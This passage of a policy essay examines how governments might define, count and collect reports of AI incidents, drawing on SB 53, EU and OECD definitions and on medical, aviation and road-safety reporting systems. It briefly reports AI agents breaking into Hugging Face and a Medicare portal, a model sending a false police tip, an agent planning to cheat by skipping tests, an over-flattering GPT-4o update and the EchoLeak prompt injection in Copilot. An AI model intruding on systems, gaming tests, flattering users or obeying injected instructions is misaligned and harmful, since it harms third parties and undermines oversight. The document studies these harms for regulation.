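In August, OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Its proposed definition, which Constantin calls narrow, covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" would bring in some near misses, but the proposal would not cover harm to the developer or to a user.

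Around the same time, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, according to Fortune (2026). A new ability like this isn't an incident under any of the definitions above, though a legislator would want to know about it.

The wider reporting duty remains a proposal. California's legislative session closed with the governor's September 30 signing deadline (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). On November 18, the state was still recommending that it "expand safety incident reporting" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations also include state-set safety standards and the power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

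From January 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement does not cover "critical safety incident", the one definition that the Hugging Face case put in doubt. A waiting period should include regular review of the reporting threshold itself.

On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack, calling it "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices and alleging that OpenAI had misled the public about the safety of its products (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Thierer, who relies on ordinary litigation to deal with harm while new rules are on hold, could fairly cite this suit as a case where existing law produced a response. The suit may also produce a more detailed account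 of the attack than any reporting form would. But the attack was already public when the attorney general began investigating, partly because the victim had noticed it. A company whose models broke into a less watchful organisation would have less reason to come forward.

This also matters for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, and adds that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

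### Five events and four definitions

The table below applies the definitions to five events. Three of them happened. One is the Hugging Face intrusion. In another, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. In the third, which Information Age reported, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The other two events are hypothetical. In one, human thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody is harmed. In the other, a person dies after long conversations with a chatbot, and the family blames the chatbot.

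The entries are interpretations of the definitions rather than official rulings, except for Cal OES's view of the intrusion. They assume that each law applies where the event occurred and to the system involved.

| Event | EU serious incident | SB 53 and RAISE | OECD incident | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Only if it did serious harm to property or breached protected rights | No, according to Cal OES; LawAI finds it unclear | Probably, as harm to property | Yes |
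| False tip to a police site | No | No | No, but perhaps a hazard | Perhaps, as a near harm |
| Breached government portal | Probably, if the agent obtained personal data | No | Probably, if the agent obtained personal data | Yes |
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | Doubtful | No | Doubtful, but a hazard | Perhaps, as a near harm |
| Death linked to a chatbot | Yes, if the chatbot at least indirectly led to it | No | Yes, if the chatbot at least indirectly led to it | Yes, because an allegation is enough |

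All five events could happen in one year without producing a report under SB 53. The theft of the weights becomes reportable only after someone dies or is injured, by which time the thieves may have had the model for months. The weights might be worth more than a billion dollars, but the definition of catastrophic risk covers what a model does, not people stealing it. The chatbot death involves one person, and the threshold is more than 50. A chatbot talking to a user in the ordinary way also probably does not count as a loss of control.

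SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, and a state can deal with chatbot deaths in another law. The danger is that someone will read too much into the number of SB 53 reports. If there were none, a legislator could not conclude that AI was doing little harm, or that catastrophe was far off, since most narrow escapes would also go unreported.

OpenAI's proposed wording would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and probably something like the portal breach, but the police tip, the stolen weights and the chatbot death would still go unreported.

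The EU definition covers the death better because it requires a causal link but not a dramatic malfunction. Companies and families will often disagree about whether that link exists. A waiting period can avoid part of this dispute by requiring reports of adverse events, at least when someone credibly connects a death to the product, and leaving investigators to determine the cause.

### One fault in a million conversations

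A threshold determines which events enter the record, but someone must still decide how to count them. In the Hugging Face case, two models running as 700 agents carried out one intrusion into one company. An analyst could defensibly record 1, 2 or 700 events, depending on whether they counted intrusions, models or agents.

Ordinary chatbots raise the same problem on a larger scale. Ezell and colleagues recount that on April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in a way that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. This single change affected everyone who talked to the updated model. Sidhu and colleagues say the field has yet to settle whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across many people or many separate deployments of a model.

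The choice of what to count can change what a government does next. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's only fault is that it tends to confuse millilitres with milligrams, and this seriously poisons twelve of its four million customers. Counting the people poisoned gives a rate of three per million, which would extend the waiting period by twelve months under the invented decision rule in the previous section. Counting the fault as one incident gives a rate of 0.25 per million, which would end the waiting period without new rules. A company allowed to choose the unit could therefore choose between these outcomes.

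What counts as one incident can also determine whether the law applies. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of 50 casualties from a "single incident". If a frontier model that had escaped its developer's control injured 60 people one at a time, over several weeks and in different cities, the developer could describe the injuries as 60 small incidents. The OECD's definition partly avoids this problem by allowing an incident to be a "series of events".

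Different purposes require different units. Engineers want to know how many distinct faults there are, because each one needs a repair. Lawmakers care more about the number of people harmed, and anyone calculating a rate needs the number of conversations. Reports can provide all three numbers if each fault counts as one incident and its report keeps running totals of the people harmed and the conversations affected. The pharmacy would then file one report listing 12 customers harmed, and update that number if a thirteenth fell ill.

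The regulator also needs a rule for when an incident ends. The simplest is to keep the incident open until the company has corrected the fault, and to open a new one if the fault returns. This gives companies a small incentive to declare a fault fixed too early, but linked incidents with the same cause would reveal when they do this repeatedly.

A reporting system that depends on people noticing events will miss some harms. If a hiring tool rejects slightly too many older applicants, no single rejection looks like an incident, and the applicant cannot tell that the tool was at fault. Advocates of wide reporting argue that it helps regulators see harms that look trivial individually but are severe in aggregate, but this requires someone to recognise each small harm. To detect the hiring tool's bias, an auditor has to compare outcomes across thousands of applicants. If the waiting period is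 meant to produce evidence about discrimination, regulators should commission such comparisons from the start.

### What a report should contain

Under SB 53, a report must give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The form does not require the model's name or version, the number of people harmed, or the suspected cause. Such a report could alert an emergency office, which is part of its purpose, but nobody could use a hundred of them to find out which models or settings were dangerous.

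Other bodies have proposed much more detailed forms. The European Commission has published templates for reports under the AI Act, the OECD has a framework of 29 criteria, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has set out components for a mandatory scheme that would include near misses. Sidhu and colleagues compare the three, and the table shows the main differences.

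| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the system | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | How people were using it, how much autonomy it had, whether several systems interacted | Detailed technical documents, such as system cards and datasheets |
| Cause | Open questions at first; the definitive cause in the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse, human error and overreliance | Detailed categories from the outset |
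| Harm | Type and severity | Type and severity | Type and severity, plus frequency and whether anyone can remedy the harm |
| People affected | Users | A wide range, including children, businesses and trade unions | Affected people and organisations |

The Commission's form resembles a report on a defective product. It would help an official find every copy of a faulty device, but its focus on users is a weakness because AI can also harm people and organizations that aren't using it, such as a pedestrian struck by a driverless car or Hugging Face, which was not a user of the models that attacked it. The OECD's criteria are better suited to finding patterns across many incidents, such as a type of product that often harms children. CSET's components would give an investigator the most information, but few companies could complete them in the first days after an accident.

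The OECD's approach is the best starting point for a waiting period, because legislators will want to compare groups of incidents more than to recall a batch. It needs one addition from the Commission's form, a field for the exact model version.

Sidhu and colleagues designed their own template on the assumption that a reporter rarely knows everything at the start. It has fields for three dates: when the incident began, when someone detected it, and when the system was working normally again. The reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. The Commission's template also includes an end date but doesn't define it, so one company might give the day it repaired the system and another the day the last victim recovered.

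An analyst needs to know both when a fault began and when the company detected it. If a fault began in June and the company detected it in August, after installing a new model version in July, an analyst who had only the detection date might blame the new version. If the gap between the two dates grows from one quarter to the next, companies are taking longer to notice their own failures. A longer gap also delays the report, because SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

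The version number lets analysts group incidents that involve the same system, but it does not fully identify that system. A company can change a chatbot's behaviour without retraining the model by editing the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions to it. Ezell and colleagues describe how such an edit in May 2025 led Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A report that gave only the model's version would not have included this change.

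The deployment setting covers what the system was intended for, what people actually used it for, and which tools or databases it could access. The difference between intended and actual use is often informative. For example, a chatbot sold to answer questions about opening hours may cause no trouble until customers ask it about medication doses.

The template requires each report to state the type of harm and describe who or what it affected. The numbers of users and non-users affected and the economic damage are optional, because they may be hard to establish early. During a waiting period, the final report should have to include the number of people harmed, because the decision rule depends on it.

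The reporter should describe what the system did separately from why it did it. In the template, observable behaviour comes first, followed by suspected causes, chosen from a list that includes the data, the model, the user's behaviour and gaps in governance. Even a short form can combine fixed categories, which make reports comparable, with a free description that records whatever the categories miss.

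Every first report should receive an ID number that later reports on the same incident must quote. Without one, an initial report and its corrected version may look like two incidents. SB 53 allows but does not require a developer to file an amended report when it learns more, so the public record could permanently reflect what the company believed on the fifteenth day.

In an adequate first report, the pharmacy might state that the incident began about March 3 (estimated), was detected on March 19 (known), and has not yet been resolved. It would identify the system as the dose chatbot on its public website, and give the exact model version and the date the chatbot's instructions were last changed. It would report that three customers became seriously ill (known) and perhaps 40 were given a wrong dose (estimated), and that the suspected cause was a confusion of units. An employee could write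 this in an hour. The final report, two months later, would replace the estimates and explain the cause.

### Records that companies must already have

A report on an agent may be impossible to complete if the company has thrown away the evidence. An agent might read an email, search a website, run a program and place an order, and the mistake could occur at any step. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and changed the system until the computer stopped working. The cause could have been the agent's training, the excessive access the user gave it, or a misunderstanding of the task. These causes have different remedies, but the broken computer would look the same in each case.

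Ezell and colleagues sort such causes into three groups. *System factors* are choices in training and design that make failures more likely. *Contextual factors* include the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. *Cognitive errors* are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind. To distinguish between these causes, an investigator needs evidence that Ezell and colleagues group into activity logs, system documentation and tool records.

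An *activity log* contains all of an agent's inputs and outputs, including the user's request, the pages the agent read and the actions it took. It also contains the *reasoning trace*, the text in which many models work through a problem before acting. A trace can be very informative; in one evaluation, it revealed an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat by skipping software tests. But traces do not always reflect the process that produced an answer, so investigators should treat them as leads and check them against the agent's actions.

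System documentation identifies the exact version of the model and the software around it, and includes a log of every change to either. Investigators may need this documentation to rerun the event. Models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless answer the next day. A faithful rerun requires the original settings as well as the original inputs. In severe cases, investigators may also need supervised access to the model.

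Tool records describe each program or service the agent could use, what the agent tried to do with it, what the tool returned, and how the agent got access. If an agent makes an unwanted purchase, the records should show whether it used a password the customer supplied or an account it created on its own. They should also include the state of the tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

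Much of the information about AI incidents never reaches the public. In 2025, researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described what had happened, but outsiders could not establish why the safeguards had failed or how well the fix worked. Ezell and colleagues conclude that investigators would need the logs, reasoning traces and records of changes to Copilot's defences.

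#### Why retention has to come first

A company has to keep these records before it knows that anything has gone wrong, because it cannot recreate them afterwards. It also can't wait for an automated alarm before it starts recording. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Retention periods are often short. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies, according to Ezell and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed with some business customers to store nothing unless the law required it. Thirty days would be enough for a fault that users notice at once but, unless the developer had set the logs aside, far too short for a case like the Medicare breach, which happened in June and was not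 known to the Australian government until September.

Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep complete logs for a default period, and extend it once an investigation begins. They also propose keeping logs longer where harm is more likely or more severe, for instance when agents can spend a user's money or handle information related to weapons. They do not say how long the default should be. A waiting period's designer could use the detection dates in earlier reports to choose a length that would have preserved the logs in, say, 95% of known cases. Companies can't report failures they haven't found, so those reports will be skewed towards quick discoveries, and the designer should add a margin.

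The company would keep most of the logs. Its reports would include redacted extracts, and investigators could request the rest if an incident was severe enough. This keeps routine reports short, but it leaves most of the evidence with a party that has an interest in the outcome. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that unauthorised changes can be detected.

Privacy is the strongest reason to keep less data. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and an agent's log may contain the private messages of people who never agreed to use the agent. Removing names helps, but researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes recover identities from anonymized data. Keeping data longer also leaves more to steal. Deleting details protects users but prevents some investigations. No technical fix removes that conflict, but strict limits on access, a fixed deletion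 date and separate storage of identities would reduce it.

### How wide to set the threshold

Thierer objects to paperwork mandates, so he would presumably prefer a narrow duty to report only critical incidents. There are good reasons to limit the duty this way, since officials can read every report, companies know what is required of them, and small firms seldom have to file. Bommasani and his colleagues would also start with a narrow duty.

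A narrow reporting duty works best when the harms are frequent and easy to recognise, and works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose an industry has 50 near misses a year and one serious injury for every hundred near misses. A two-year waiting period would then produce about a hundred near misses and, on average, one injury. If the law required reports only of serious injuries, there would be a 37% chance that investigators received no reports at all. If it covered near misses, they would have about a hundred cases to study.

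The calculation assumes that near misses and injuries have similar causes and that their ratio is stable, neither of which is certain for AI. Pharmacists may catch the chatbot's obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, in which case regulators would learn about the less dangerous mistakes from near misses. Regulators can still use near misses if they study them carefully and check them against the injuries that do occur.

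CSET's researchers argue for mandatory reporting of every incident, whatever its severity, and of near misses too. Requiring a full report on each one could overwhelm both companies and the government. Suppose a large company records 10,000 near misses in a quarter and a full report takes an hour. At 500 working hours per employee, the company would need 20 people working only on reports, and the government would need enough staff to read them. If the company instead submitted a total for each type of near miss and full reports on a random sample of 200, one employee could write those reports in less than half the quarter. The sample would still be large enough to estimate the share of near misses with a given cause to within about seven percentage points.

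A sample can miss a rare and alarming event, so some near misses need a report every time. A frontier model escaping its developer's control belongs in that group whether or not anyone is harmed, as do the theft of a frontier model's weights and an agent breaking into someone else's system. These events should be rare enough to make full reports practical. If they turn out to be common, it is more important for the government to know that than to shorten the forms.

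Small firms could file full reports only for deaths and serious injuries, and an annual total for everything else. This would lose some information, especially from businesses that use another company's model in a new and risky way. Exempting small firms entirely would also lose the reports of the pharmacy's poisonings.

The designers may have to change the threshold they choose, as California is now considering. If the state widens its definition in 2027, reports will probably increase even if AI has become no more dangerous. To keep the years comparable, each report should identify the clause that the event met, and the agency should keep publishing the total under the old definition beside the new one. SB 53 already requires a developer to give the reasons an incident qualifies, so California could record the clause without adding a field to its form.

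## Getting the reports to arrive: lessons from medicine and transport

Even a well-drawn threshold produces no records if the people who know about events don't report them. Medicine has collected such reports for decades, yet *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, which pools surveys of healthcare workers, found that about 45% had come across a harmful event involving a medical device and only about 17% had ever reported one. The gap is large, though the two figures come from different sets of surveys and the results varied widely.

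*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes each reporting system by seven design choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding somebody accountable for it |
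| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or outsiders; regulators or other bodies |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the danger has developed | A flaw, exposure to the flaw, a near miss or actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential (the receiver knows the name and protects it) or anonymous |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

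The reporting threshold defines which types of incident to report and how far the danger must have developed. Most other design choices follow from the policy goal. Suppose an engineer realises that she set up the pharmacy's dose chatbot wrongly. An agency that wants to learn from her mistake should make sure she risks little by reporting it, but if it wants to hold somebody accountable, it needs her name and the power to act on it. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both, and they suggest that a government with both goals may need two systems. In the nine industries they studied, regulators usually run the mandatory systems, and agencies without enforcement powers run the ones designed for learning.

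A decision rule needs a count that companies can't shrink by staying silent, and only a duty to report can provide one. This is true even though a voluntary and forgiving system seems to suit a waiting period, which is supposed to be for learning.

### The FDA's device database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause one if they happened again. They usually have 30 days to report, or five if the public needs urgent protection (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

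The duty on manufacturers produced 4.4 million reports to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. Hospitals supply only about 0.5% of MAUDE's reports and voluntary reporters about 0.7%, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, which uses the American figures as a comparison.

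Doctors give mundane reasons for not reporting events. In *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, a survey of about 250 American doctors, 68% said they might not report an event because they didn't know how, 68% because they had no time, and 55% because they didn't know they should. Fear of a lawsuit was not among the three most common answers. An AI product could remove most of these obstacles with a button that attaches the conversation and the model version to a report, so the user only has to describe the harm.

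Many of the manufacturers' reports come late. BMJ Group's headline figure for late reports is more than 1.2 million, but over half of those had missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell when they were due. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, including 1,004 reports of deaths, and two thirds of these arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could have dealt with much of the problem by pressing three companies. An agency that receives AI reports could publish each company's share of on-time reports every quarter and count any report with a missing date as late.

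#### The summary channel

For about twenty years, the FDA also let selected manufacturers bypass MAUDE by sending quarterly summaries of certain events to a database the public could not see. It granted 108 of these exemptions, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. The agency said the summaries covered "well-understood" problems and left its staff free to look for new ones. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* reports that after journalists exposed the channel in 2019, the FDA closed it and released the records, which contained 5.7 million incidents.

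MAUDE contained 84 reports of harm related to surgical staplers, while the FDA acknowledged nearly 10,000 in the hidden channel. A surgeon who checked the public record would have seen less than 1% of the reports. Even a recent head of the FDA had not known that the channel existed, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*. The FDA also failed to enforce its own rule against reporting deaths through the channel, which exempted only some deaths linked to older heart valves. Manufacturers filed 59 other deaths there, and the journalists found corrections for only eight.

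Summaries are still a reasonable way to report near misses and other frequent, minor events. They belong in the same public record as the full reports, and every total should include the number of events they cover. The FDA's successor programme, which allows quarterly summaries of malfunctions, makes these events harder to count than they should be. KFF Health News gives the example of a summary of 156 injuries, which would appear in MAUDE as one report with a note attached. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 552 of 903 AI devices were eligible for summary reporting.

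#### AI devices in MAUDE

MAUDE contains few reports about AI devices. Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, and 594 of those reports concerned just two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and found reports on only 36.

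The other devices are not necessarily safe. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the AI devices in Ren and colleagues' sample, and 22 of those had no report in MAUDE and no safety notice in a collection from 18 European countries. Some of those manufacturers may have found the fault before it hurt anyone, which would be a success, and a search by product name can miss reports. Still, an analyst who relied on these two sources would have had no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices.

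A large number of reports doesn't prove that a device is dangerous, either. Babic and colleagues point out that the makers of the two most-reported products may simply be more diligent than others. Users caused many of the glucose monitor's reported malfunctions, in one case by using an expired test strip. Both deaths in the sample involved users of this monitor, but neither was attributed to the device in the report. By contrast, a remote heart-rate monitoring system had only two reports, but both were of failures to send an emergency alert.

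The dispute over TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, shows how hard it is to establish that AI caused a harm. Before the manufacturer added AI to TruDi in 2021, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By late 2025 it had received at least 100 malfunction reports, including ten injuries, according to Vice's *AI Powered Tools in the Operating Room Is Probably a Bad Idea*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. Two stroke victims have sued, blaming the AI. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, replies that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. The FDA does not determine the cause of such events, as Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) notes, so it remains unclear whether the AI was responsible. A waiting period should include funding for investigators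 to examine at least the deaths and a sample of the injuries.

Like bias in a hiring tool, some faults in medical AI show up only across many cases. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have the disease. The device is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. They propose that manufacturers also report every quarter on changes in how people use a device and how well it performs. In November 2026 ECRI, a non-profit organisation, said it would work with the FDA to track AI devices in hospitals, and it is looking for hospitals to help develop the method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026).

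The FDA is also replacing its databases with a platform, launched in March 2026, that publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. The FDA planned to move device reports there by the end of May. Researchers will see the reports sooner, but the change doesn't address the ones that manufacturers never file.

An AI waiting period should copy MAUDE by requiring manufacturers to report events that their products *may* have caused. The comparison is limited because the FDA starts with a list of authorised devices and a known manufacturer for each, while no agency has such a list for chatbots, hiring tools or agents. Even with the FDA's list, reports involving AI are hard to find in its data. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes researchers screening reports by hand because the standard device categories have no code for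 AI.

### NASA's confidential reports

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, and the FAA handed the programme to NASA the following year.

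NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System and removes names from the reports before sharing them. With some exceptions, including accidents and crimes, the FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it. A pilot who accidentally strays from an assigned altitude has a selfish reason to report it quickly, because the report can prevent a suspension if the FAA learns of the mistake another way. The system has received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim credit it with uncovering hazards that no other source had revealed.

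American railways have a similar confidential reporting system to the one for pilots, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral receiver were evidently not enough to secure wide participation. One difference is that railway workers can use their system only if their employer takes part, whereas pilots can use theirs without anyone's permission. If an AI waiting period includes a confidential channel, engineers should be able to use it whether or not their company takes part.

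*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary AI reporting hub along these lines. It would be housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards but does not enforce laws, and would cost $10–25 million a year. Companies that shared their incidents would get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's, and employees who reported credible threats would be protected from retaliation.

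Engineers could learn a good deal from the hub, but its designers could offer companies less in return for reports than NASA offers pilots. Pilots report partly because doing so protects them from penalties the FAA could otherwise impose. During a waiting period, the government has suspended or postponed the rules whose penalties it could waive, so a promise of immunity gives an AI company little reason to report, except as protection from existing laws and lawsuits. Wei and Heim add that AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and that the industry has almost no trade unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

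Voluntary reports also can't show how often something happens. If reports of a fault double, the fault may have become more common, or a newsletter may have reminded people to report it. A waiting period can use a confidential channel to discover unfamiliar dangers, but its decision rule should not depend on how many reports the channel receives.

### Crash reports by government order

The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), took the opposite approach in June 2021. It used its existing powers to order makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes or face large fines. The order covered driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. Companies had to report a crash if the system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had an easily checked outcome, such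 as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated airbag. They did not have to decide whether the software was at fault.

Those triggers are the best feature of the order, because a company can't dispute whether an airbag inflated. The order also shows that a government can collect data without adopting new safety rules. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to design adverse event reporting for AI, credits the original one-day deadline with helping the agency find software faults quickly.

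NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car was towed, or minor driverless crashes with no more than $1,000 of damage. These changes spare companies some trivial reports, but unless analysts adjust for them, the totals for 2024 and 2026 will appear to show an improvement that may not exist.

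The order also showed that manufacturers differ widely in how they learn of crashes. Some receive data from the car within minutes, while others find out only if a customer complains or the police call. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes in NHTSA's first figures, published in 2022. Tesla had many cars with such systems on the road, but it also collected far more data from them than most of its rivals. NHTSA warned readers not to use the figures to rank manufacturers.

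AI developers differ in the same way. A company that runs a model on its own servers can search conversations for signs of harm, unless it has promised a customer not to store them. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download may never learn what people do with it. If both file honest reports, the company that monitors its users will look more dangerous. Each report should therefore state how the company learned of the event, and each company should state once a year what share of its models' use it can observe. The regulator could then compare companies that can observe similar shares.

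A company can also file on time and leave out the most important fact. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its early reports to NHTSA. The company later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. A reporting law that penalized only the failure to file would not have covered this omission.

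The comparison with AI is weakest on the order's main strength, which is that crashes are easy to detect. A crash happens at one place and time, it leaves wreckage, and police officers often attend. AI has no direct equivalent of an airbag deployment. The closest might be a hospital admission, a payment that a customer reverses, or a security team's discovery of an intruder. Regulators could require a report when such an event occurs and an AI system was involved shortly beforehand. This would work for the pharmacy's poisonings but not for a slow change in somebody's mental health.

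### Accelerated approval, where the evidence comes later

A waiting period lets companies sell products now on the understanding that evidence will follow. The FDA has made this bargain with drug companies since 1992 through accelerated approval. A company can sell a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumour, but must then run confirmatory trials to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

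Many of those trials ran late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals since the programme began. Of these, 104 had unfinished trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date, a few by more than five years. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, went on sale in 2011. In 2019 its confirmatory trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 while the manufacturer and the FDA argued over it.

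Once a drug is on sale, its manufacturer earns money whether or not the trial finishes, and a bad result would end those earnings. Patients who can get the drug from their doctor also have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approving a drug, mandated progress reports twice a year, and sped up the process for withdrawing approval. An AI waiting period could borrow all three measures. For example, a developer could keep its exemption from new rules only while its promised studies were on schedule.

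Despite its delays, the programme compares well with having no obligation at all. Most AI medical devices reach the American market because they resemble an existing device, and their makers usually don't have to run a trial afterwards. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. That is very few, even considering that many of these devices carry less risk than a new cancer drug.

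The FDA can enforce the bargain because it can take a drug off the market. Under most of the proposed AI waiting periods, companies need no permission to sell their products, so the only thing a government can withdraw is the exemption. Withdrawing it works only if the government has already drafted the rules that would then apply.

### One model behind many products

In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. So a customer who gets a wrong dose from the pharmacy's chatbot will probably call the pharmacy. The pharmacy may know nothing about the underlying model, whose developer may know nothing about the customer. If the same model also answers questions for a clinic and a health insurer, each business may see only one odd mistake, so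 nobody will notice that the mistakes form a pattern.

A duty that applies only to developers would miss most of this. Businesses that use a model should have to pass serious complaints to its developer, and the developer should have to combine them into one report on the underlying fault. Pesticides pose a similar problem because the harm can occur far from the factory. The American system for tracking that harm draws on farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison control centres and several government agencies. The system is complicated, but one that relied on manufacturers alone would miss harm to people they never meet.

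More sources also make the record more complete. A study of collisions between birds and aircraft estimated that 91% reached the FAA's records. One central system provided most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%.

Many channels can be confusing, however. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap. Wei and Heim describe a simpler model, in which callers report an oil spill or a railway accident to one national centre run by the US Coast Guard, which forwards the report to the right agency. Gailmard and colleagues would prefer to extend existing systems, so that reports of faulty medical AI go to the FDA and reports of aviation problems go to NASA. The two ideas are compatible if every agency adds the same few questions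 to its form, including whether an AI system was involved and which model it used.

Users often can't answer those questions. A rejected job applicant may not know that software read the application, and a caller may not realise that the voice was synthetic. People should therefore be able to file the form by describing only what happened to them, and the company should have to fill in whether AI played a part.

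There are few working examples to learn from. By November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specifically for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim (2026), an updated version of the study. China also requires providers to give users a way to report problems.

### Fines, detection and lawsuits

A company deciding whether to report an incident will consider what disclosure would cost and how likely the incident is to come to light anyway. Suppose disclosure would cost a pharmacy an expected $2 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If the pharmacy stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the incident comes to light and it bears the same cost plus a fine. Staying silent then has an expected cost of 0.1 × (2 + fine), in millions of dollars, which exceeds the cost of reporting only if the fine is above $18 million.

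In general, if *C* is the cost of disclosure and *p* the chance of discovery, the fine must exceed *C*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If reports from customers and doctors raise the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of just over $2 million is enough. If legal protection cuts the cost of disclosure to $500,000 while the chance of discovery stays at 10%, the fine must exceed $4.5 million. A government unwilling to impose huge fines can therefore get the same result by opening more channels for reports or protecting those who report. The calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, which lead some companies to report even when it doesn't pay.

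Companies also use gaps in the wording of reporting rules. Some state data breach laws did not require a report if the stolen data were encrypted, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, states that closed the gap had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

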